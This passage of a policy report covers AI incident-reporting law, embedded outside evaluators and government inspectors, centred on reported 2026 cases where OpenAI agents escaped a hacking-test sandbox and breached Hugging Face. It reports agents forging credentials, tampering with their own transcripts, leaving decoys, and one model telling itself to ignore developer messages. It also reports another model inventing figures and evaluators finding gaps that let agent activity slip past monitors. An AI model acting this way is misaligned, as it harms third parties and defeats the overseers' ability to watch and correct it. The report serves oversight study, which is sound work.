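| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
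| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

Data breach laws usually require the victim to give notice, but the victim may not know who the attacker was. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had stopped the intrusion, analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and told law enforcement, but it still did not know which model had attacked it. Only OpenAI could identify the model, and OpenAI did not know either until four days later.

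OpenAI then disclosed the incident publicly within a day, so a legal deadline would have made little difference. The harmful delay came earlier. The staff who handled the July outage did not know that colleagues had seen agents passing messages in late May, and OpenAI has since accepted that some early signs should have triggered a faster response. A report to a regulator in June might have prompted someone to ask about those signs, but the state laws would not have required one.

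### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents, which all three define the same way. The definition has four categories, and an event qualifies if it fits any of them.

| Category | Does the Hugging Face breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody was hurt |
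| Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No. The damage was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt |
| A model uses deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

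The first three categories all require actual harm. If a foreign spy agency stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until someone was injured. By then the government would probably already know something was wrong.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, analyzed the fourth category a few days after OpenAI's announcement and found doubt at every step. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. They considered it arguable that the breach fell outside the exception for evaluations. Materially increased catastrophic risk seemed to them the hardest requirement to meet, because the breach injured nobody and cost little, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise its potential for harm.

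California's law probably does not exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that it expressly does. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking.

The evidence of deception is stronger now than when Arnold and Llerena wrote. OpenAI's August account describes agents forging administrator credentials to get further into the company's own systems. A forged credential misrepresents who is asking for access, which sounds like deception. OpenAI could answer that using one is like breaking in with a copied key, which doesn't deceive anyone. Hugging Face also found decoy activity in its records, but the definition counts only deception against the developer.

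On catastrophic risk, Arnold and Llerena give too much weight to how little damage the breach did. The legal test is whether the event demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe, which a nearly harmless event can do. The agents escaped their developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, both of which count towards catastrophic risk under the law. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot". A state would still have to show that the breach made a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion materially more likely, and nobody knows how a court would measure that.

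By the end of August, there was a reasonable argument that OpenAI had a duty to report. But California's 15-day deadline, counted from the day OpenAI made the connection, would have passed on 4 August. Arnold and Llerena are therefore right in their main complaint that a developer has to decide whether an event involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe before anyone has investigated, even though the report is meant to help officials find that out.

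The company also makes that decision alone. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to meet the California and European rules, staff investigate a possible incident and then analyse whether any law requires a report. If they decide that none does, officials have no routine way to find out that they considered it. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach. Outsiders cannot check whether California's emergency office was among them, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

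Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong and that the bill had to be one the governor would sign. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous attempt. This reasonably explains why the threshold is so high but does little to justify it, since a four-line report takes a developer very little effort.

### Deadlines and contents

The EU's reporting rules are easier to apply to the Hugging Face breach. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets the deadlines.

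| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Contents | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | The same four items | Harm, chain of events, model involved, the company's response and, later, the root cause |
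| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and national authorities |

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that Europe's deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. Under the five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 25 July, without first deciding whether its agents were deceptive. It is less clear that the Code covers an internal research model, because the EU's duties mostly concern models on its market.

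*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* treats New York's 72-hour limit as a marked departure from California's law. Once the limit takes effect in January 2027, a developer covered by both laws will have to report to New York 12 days before its California report is due, so California's longer deadline will be of little use.

A short deadline means officials get an incomplete account. OpenAI needed more than five weeks after it made the connection to publish its full report. The Code allows for this by requiring updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California lets a developer amend its first report but does not require it to, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack.

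The American reports would also contain very little. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York requires the same four items as California. OpenAI published more than that on its website on 21 July. Arnold and Llerena list questions officials would still need answered, such as how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether anything similar had happened before, and when testing would restart. OpenAI answered many of these in August, including the embarrassing one about earlier warnings, but a less forthcoming company could have answered none of them and still complied.

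Congress has not set a federal deadline. A 2024 House bill would have had the government's standards institute collect voluntary reports of AI incidents, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of September 2025, which is mainly about testing advanced systems, will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The only current federal requirement is the White House's October demand for incident reports, which specifies no penalty.

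A federal standard could also leave California with less information. The state's emergency office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if the reporting standard is at least as strict, even if it doesn't require any report to California. A developer could then comply by reporting only to the federal government, and California would depend on federal officials to pass the report on. OpenAI is already working on proposals for reporting to the federal government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

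### OpenAI's own rules

Some worrying behaviour falls outside all of these laws. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI officials knew about this but did not announce it, and that the company later said it was not a security incident. The Next Web found that the episode did not fit cleanly into any of the European categories.

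After Reuters reported on the wiki, OpenAI published a framework on 16 September for disclosing misaligned behaviour, including cases that harmed nobody. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams decide what to do with it. An employee who thinks a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership if the teams disagree.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's three tracks for disclosing incidents. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other companies or people, go through a longer process. OpenAI may issue an early notice while it investigates, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

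The first two tracks compare well with the law. Six business days is about half of California's 15 days, and the framework covers many events that no state requires a developer to report. The third track is weaker because it has no fixed deadline, even though it includes the cases in which outsiders most need prompt notice. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face breach on this track, and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably have gone there too.

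OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries telling itself to ignore the developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched a public site for other people's exposed access keys, then invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. The oldest case dated from October 2025, 11 months before publication. OpenAI warned that the six cases could not show how often such things happen and did not cover the full range or severity of what the framework includes.

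A regulator could learn a lot from reports like these, and the framework gives employees a way to push for disclosure. But OpenAI makes its promise to the public, so no official can directly enforce it or demand the cases OpenAI left out.

### What pilots and device makers report

Aviation has encouraged people to report their own mistakes for more than 50 years. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks before and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

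The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. In 1976 it handed the reports over to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if there was no crime or accident and the pilot has no recent violations. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

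Denmark provides a clearer test of immunity, because the law changed abruptly. In 2001 its parliament made reporting compulsory for pilots and air traffic controllers, protected those who reported within 72 hours from punishment, and made it an offence to break their confidentiality. Peter Nørbjerg, who worked for the Danish air traffic control service, wrote that the service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. The number of such events had presumably not tripled in a year, so controllers must have left most of them unreported before the law changed.

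These schemes protect individuals, whereas AI laws place the duty to report on companies. The FAA also waives penalties for airlines that admit a violation and correct it, but protecting companies is riskier. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the agency that it had flown 46 aircraft without compulsory inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor let the aircraft keep flying, and they made more than 1,400 flights before Southwest inspected them and found cracks in six. A company should get this kind of immunity only if it stops the dangerous activity at once, and someone other than the official who usually deals with the company should check that it has.

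American makers of medical devices resemble AI developers more closely, because they have a legal duty to report and no general immunity. They have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, or five working days if the danger requires urgent action. In 1986, Congress's auditors found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. Hospitals had no federal duty to report until Congress gave them one in 1990.

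Manufacturers do better, but not very well. Everhart and colleagues (2025, *BMJ*) examined 4.4 million reports that manufacturers filed between 2019 and 2022. About 71% reached the FDA within 30 days, and 9% took more than six months. These figures leave out incidents that manufacturers never reported. An AI regulator that required incident reports would have the same problem, because it could count late reports but not missing ones.

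### A wider trigger

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report whatever is most likely to change officials' or the public's beliefs about the risks. That includes unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security. This is much better than waiting for deaths, but a rule based on unexpected behaviour would leave the developer to judge what must be reported, because only the developer knows what it expected.

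A more factual test would be whether a model used a system or network that its developer had not authorised it to use. Nobody would need to establish deception or estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The test would cover both the Hugging Face breach and the internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May. With a 15-day deadline, California would have heard about the internet access by mid-June, around a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. Its officials might not have grasped the report's importance, but they could have asked OpenAI whether it had blocked the access.

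The FDA has a similar rule for near misses. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The agency also treats a manufacturer as aware of most reportable events as soon as any employee is. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have counted its reporting deadline from July on the grounds that the team that saw the problem in May had not told the right people.

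Officials could cope with many false alarms if each developer filed only a few dozen reports a year. Suppose that ten developers each file 50 reports a year, and only five of the 500 matter. If each report takes half a day to read, reading them all takes 250 working days, or slightly more than one person's year. Officials could not keep up if developers had to report every misbehaving run separately. OpenAI's search for past misbehaviour covered billions of runs, so one reportable run in every million would mean thousands of reports from a single company.

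Developers could instead group incidents with the same cause into one report, and file minor ones quarterly. But grouped reports can hide how often a product fails. For years the FDA let some manufacturers file summaries of familiar problems, which it kept out of its public database. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that, for 2016, the database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while manufacturers had sent the FDA nearly 10,000 malfunction reports in summary form. Surgeons who checked the database would have thought the staplers far safer than they were. The FDA ended the programme that year and released the old reports. AI regulators could accept grouped reports if each one gave the number of incidents and described the worst.

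A harder problem is that companies have an incentive not to look for incidents, because every deadline here runs from when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it. Arnold and Llerena point out a related danger in laws that tie reporting to risk assessments without setting minimum standards for those assessments, since a company can avoid reporting by doing a worse assessment. Monitoring can give early warning. OpenAI calculated afterwards that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning, which it had not been running on these evaluations, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

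Immunity would remove one reason companies have for not looking for incidents, but it would not fund the monitoring. A reporting duty needs a minimum standard for monitoring, at least for agents that can run code or might reach the internet. Companies should also have to record why they decided not to report a close case. Medical device makers already keep files on these decisions, which FDA inspectors can read. A similar file on the Hugging Face breach would show how OpenAI interpreted the word "deceptive".

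### Who receives the reports

California's emergency office must review every incident report from a developer. It may also review reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have sent one on 16 July, although it could not have named the developer. The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The list includes neither foreign governments nor companies that might be the next victims.

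From January 2027, the office must also send the governor and legislature an annual report that combines incidents and removes the companies' names. NASA can disguise one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but California has only a handful of large developers, so an honest description of a breach like Hugging Face's would identify the company. The office will have to choose between a vague report and one whose details reveal which companies were involved.

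New York's office could, without new legislation, make rules requiring developers to report events that harmed nobody, whereas the reporting section of California's law lets the emergency office make rules only to accept federal standards. Neither state can do much about a threat to national security, and Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead there. They want states to share reports with it, and want the federal government to use a clause in the EU's AI Act that lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries.

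Some reports should go to affected companies as well as governments. After the July breach, OpenAI told the supplier of the package service about the flaws its agents had found, and contacted the owners of other services where the agents had used exposed passwords. This worked because OpenAI chose to do it and knew whom to contact. If a developer confidentially reported a similar flaw only to California, the reporting section would give the state's emergency office no express power to warn other companies that use the same software.

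## What can outside evaluators learn by working inside a developer?

Disclosure and incident reporting give a regulator only what the developer has noticed and written down. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer, with access to its systems, staff and documents, so they can look for problems it has missed. So far, all of these evaluators have come from private organisations, at the developer's invitation. Their results show what skilled outsiders can find when a developer cooperates, but government inspectors could not count on the same cooperation or, for now, the same skill.

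### Testing a model and examining a company

OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Testers usually reach the model through an API, which lets their software send it tasks over the internet. They can learn whether the model would help someone build a weapon, or how long a job it can finish alone. But they learn little about the company. The risk from an AI agent used inside it depends on which systems the agent can enter, whether anyone watches it and what happens after an alarm, and testers can't see any of that through an API.

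OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. The figure may well have been accurate for the activity it counted, but it could still mislead people. Someone inside the company could have asked what it left out.

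Their paper, from the research organisation GovAI, defines embedded evaluators as outsiders whose access is comparable to that of employees doing similar work. They accept that such evaluators could in principle work from home, as remote employees do, so most of the benefit comes from the access. They still prefer an office visit because sensitive material can stay on the company's own machines, and because evaluators can question staff more easily and pick up context.

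Evaluators with this access can also study a model while the company is still training it. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it might be undergoing a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. A model may later learn to stop writing such things, and a tester who sees only the finished version would then find nothing wrong.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

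METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Some agent activity was not reaching the monitors, and the monitors were fairly easy to fool. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Hayek and Scott described this sort of local knowledge, and the evaluator acquired enough of it in three weeks to be useful.

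Anthropic fixed one of the gaps less than 24 hours after METR pointed it out. Being inside the company probably helped, because METR could raise the problem without going through a regulator. But nothing obliged Anthropic to respond. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report describes no formal procedure for when a company declines to fix a problem.

The visit was also narrow. METR's account does not mention testing what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether a person reads it in time to stop the agent. Anthropic has said it has not extensively evaluated this stage itself. METR and Anthropic made only tentative plans for a follow-up.

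METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also drew on confidential information from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies let METR try their most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire about how they used and monitored the models. They approved which confidential facts METR could publish but could not veto the report itself. METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Through the questionnaire, METR learned facts that the companies had not published, without needing an office at all four.

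### Two visits to OpenAI

After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, it invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate what its agents had done. OpenAI first gave their three researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. When the first set of transcripts of the agents' work proved inadequate, the researchers asked for more, and OpenAI supplied them. The researchers concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how their tasks were scored. An investigator would struggle to learn that from the damage at Hugging Face.

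The researchers could not question the model that had done most of the hacking, and they had no direct access to data about the infrastructure it had used. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages that agents had left for one another. At ten seconds a message, one person would need more than 400 working days to read the messages alone. The researchers spent about $400,000 on having other AI agents do much of the reading. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that these agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

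The team estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity, and agents had tampered with the record in about 7% of the transcripts the team reviewed. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the published report, apart from an agreed description of the visit's scope and terms. The researchers disclosed most of these limits, so readers can judge how far to trust the rest of the report.

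In the same summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring, from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

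OpenAI received a 61-page report on that test. The public got a broad summary in October, more than two months after the visit ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to reveal the redacted material independently. The evaluators said they expected future evaluations to be more open.

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, the day after the monitoring test ended. Neither assignment covered the search that uncovered the breach, so the evaluators probably did not know about it, and their presence at the company did not lead OpenAI to notify Australia any sooner.

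### Seven questions to settle first

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to answer before a visit begins, and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can reach; model alignment | All of these, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All of these, with the same access as staff doing similar work |
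| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until the work is done; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they visit? | At the developer's choice; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | Constant presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal liability | Both sides agree them in advance, and pay never depends on the findings |
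| What do they publish? | Nothing; the fact of the visit; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board; a government | A senior employee, then the board; later, a government as a last resort |

Evaluators working inside a developer can use systems, staff and documents together, so that each corrects the others. For example, a policy may require a person to review every alarm, while the alarm log shows a long queue and the engineer on duty explains that everyone ignores one noisy category. But staff may be less frank when an evaluator is in the room, or may move awkward conversations to places evaluators cannot see.

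They argue for a permanent presence because a report on a fast-changing company is soon out of date. Evaluators who stay can check that a repair still works a month later, and can start on a new incident without waiting for contracts and laptops. But evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years tend to become friendly with them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between companies, or having colleagues who do not work at the developer review their findings. Rotation is difficult because each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and there are few people to rotate.

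They mention that developers nervous about bad publicity could be offered an exit clause, which would let them block publication of the findings as long as they disclosed that the visit took place. This might persuade more companies to take part, but the published reports would then come mostly from companies with little to hide. They recommend a better arrangement, in which evaluators would control their text, developers could remove sensitive details but not embarrassing conclusions, and readers would learn whether a redaction had affected the conclusions. The developer would then say publicly which recommendations it accepted, when it would act on them, and why it rejected any others.

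They concede three main drawbacks. The first is that evaluators will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and may remember them. Contracts can limit this risk by making evaluators wait before joining a competitor, as some American bank examiners must before working for a bank they supervised. An evaluator with such a contract may be a smaller risk than an employee, who can often join a rival immediately.

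The second drawback is legal and reputational risk. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a breach of its systems, and an evaluator's notes could end up in court too. Charnock and colleagues say that developers will largely have to accept the risk of embarrassment, because the purpose of the evaluation is to find faults. They also recognise a serious problem with voluntary access, because a company that lets evaluators in takes on legal risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. That is a good argument for compulsory assessments, although their paper mainly urges developers to begin now.

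The third drawback is the time it takes. Developers must vet visitors, supervise them and explain systems to them, much as they do with new employees. Evaluators are scarcer than developers' staff, and a group that sends its best people to work inside one company may have to stop testing other companies' models. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh these drawbacks. They may be right, but their evidence is a handful of short visits, and they say nobody seems to have tried an embedded assessment of the controls that limit what agents can access.

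### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. He promised them desks, company laptops, continuing access and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support, though Nadella warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

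Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

- Evaluators should have no owner, significant business or findings-dependent payment that ties them to the developer.
- Each developer should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
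- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, subject to a short redaction process, and able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering results, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

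Some of the signatories work for METR, Transluce and other outside evaluators, so they had an interest in favourable terms. But there is good evidence for the condition about money. Gujarat's pollution auditors became much more honest once a central fund paid them and factories no longer chose them.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter came out. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The evaluators will test models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If that counts as significant business,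 as it seems to, the arrangement fails the signatories' first condition.

Anthropic has acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. It is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which would be much closer to the Gujarat model. The deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic has promised to bring in other evaluators.

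One of them may be METR, which was discussing a role paid for from its own funds, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though it does accept free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Very few people know how to do this work, and many of them have worked together, so a developer would find it hard to hire an expert evaluator whom nobody could accuse of bias. Disclosing the ties and using several evaluators is probably the best available answer.

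### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
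| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed run. OpenAI has agreed in principle to another test of its monitoring.

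Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the clearest. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it looks bad. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can say how much the redactions weaken its case. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge.

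According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that an employee outside the approved group can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before it dismissed him, called OpenAI's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

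The rule about employees matters more than the missing documents. An evaluator with a complete set of logs may still need an employee to explain which logs nobody reads, and the person most willing to explain may not be someone managers would put on a list. Before the Hugging Face breach, an evaluator who could talk freely to staff might have connected what one OpenAI team saw in May with the outage another team handled in July.

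OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI's list of what it will share includes source code, unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring systems, which few outsiders have ever seen. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that a truly independent investigation would not let the company set different terms for each assessor. Different tasks need different access, but the employee rule has little to do with the task.

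Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer without telling outsiders much, so a regulator should not count it as outside scrutiny the way it might count METR's.

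### The White House accord

OpenAI linked the November agreements to the accord that the leaders of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess it, and make a board committee responsible for receiving reports and getting problems fixed.

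President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). It also creates no government-appointed auditor and no common way of testing, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. The signatories did agree that it might make sense to turn the steps into law.

For two months the accord had no timetable. On 3 December the companies met the Super Intelligence Force and agreed to hire an external auditor, set up the internal team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a meeting of the board committee by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire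 auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dates are still voluntary and that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Each company will hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have little to audit against. A good auditor could use the month to tell the company if its draft standards are too weak. A company could also meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract for a small job, which outsiders would have trouble distinguishing from a thorough audit.

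The accord does not require auditors to work inside the companies. The companies promised an independent assessment of their controls, which an auditor could attempt from documents and interviews. Each company decides whether to also give its auditor a desk, a laptop and unrestricted access to the codebase.

### What reaches a government

The most dependable way for officials to learn what embedded evaluators have found is to read their public reports. Before METR's visit, a regulator in Canberra or Sacramento had little reason to suspect that a leading developer's monitors were missing some of its agents' activity. Afterwards, that regulator could ask every developer whether its monitors had the same gap. But the company reviews the public version before release, and the 61 pages that OpenAI received would be more useful to an official than the summary.

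California may get a little more information. Its law requires large developers to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, without specifying who must have carried it out, so a natural reading includes assessments by METR or Accenture. A developer could argue that a test of its monitors is not an assessment of catastrophic risk. Even if the law did cover the test, the developer would write the summary itself.

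Under the accord, auditors are to report their findings to a committee of the company's own board. Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action. He also said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to say they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The December commitments do not include sending the auditors' reports to the government, so the force would have to ask for them.

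Courts could also order the disclosure of some of this material. California sued OpenAI in November over losing control of its agents, and the state's lawyers might now seek the full version of an evaluator's report. That would help establish what went wrong, but a lawsuit is a slow way to find out what is happening now.

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators send a largely unredacted report directly to a named government body if the company's managers and board both fail to deal with a very serious problem, such as an imminent threat to safety. The agreement would specify in advance what triggers a report and who receives it. They list this among the next steps rather than in their starting package, because companies may refuse to invite evaluators who can report them. But under present arrangements, the company mostly decides whether to tell a government.

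The Medicare breach shows how much the terms of an evaluator's access matter. Suppose that on 12 August an OpenAI employee had mentioned the breach to an evaluator working under the terms Apollo has since accepted. If the employee was not on the approved list, the evaluator would have had to involve OpenAI before discussing it properly. The evaluator could have published only with OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof, and Apollo plans only two reports from a four-month pilot. Services Australia would probably not have heard about the breach any sooner.

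## Should governments station their own inspectors inside AI companies?

The United States has stationed resident inspectors inside its nuclear power plants since 1978. A resident inspector is a government employee based permanently at a regulated firm or site who can report problems to the government without the owner's permission. American bank regulators have also long kept examiners inside the largest banks. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator let an aircraft maker's own employees do much of the checking.

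### Nuclear power plants

Before 1978, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission worked out of five regional offices. They typically visited each operating reactor twice a month for a few days, and spent only about a quarter of their time inspecting. From 1974 to 1976, the agency tried basing inspectors near the reactors at two locations. Those inspectors spent more time on site, learned more about the plants, and showed no clear sign of having lost their objectivity, according to *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980).

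The NRC then compared four arrangements: basing an inspector near a cluster of plants, putting one at each site full time, inspecting running reactors around the clock, or adding constant monitoring of the control room. It chose one inspector at each site, which it expected to more than double inspectors' time on site for 30% more money. It recognised that this option carried the greatest risk to objectivity, because the inspector would usually work alone among the plant's staff. A House committee had the same worry, and also doubted that any one person knew enough to oversee a whole plant.

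In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that summer the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to station two or more inspectors at most sites. Greher et al. called having a colleague present the best protection against losing objectivity. Specialists from the regional offices still covered subjects the resident inspectors did not know well.

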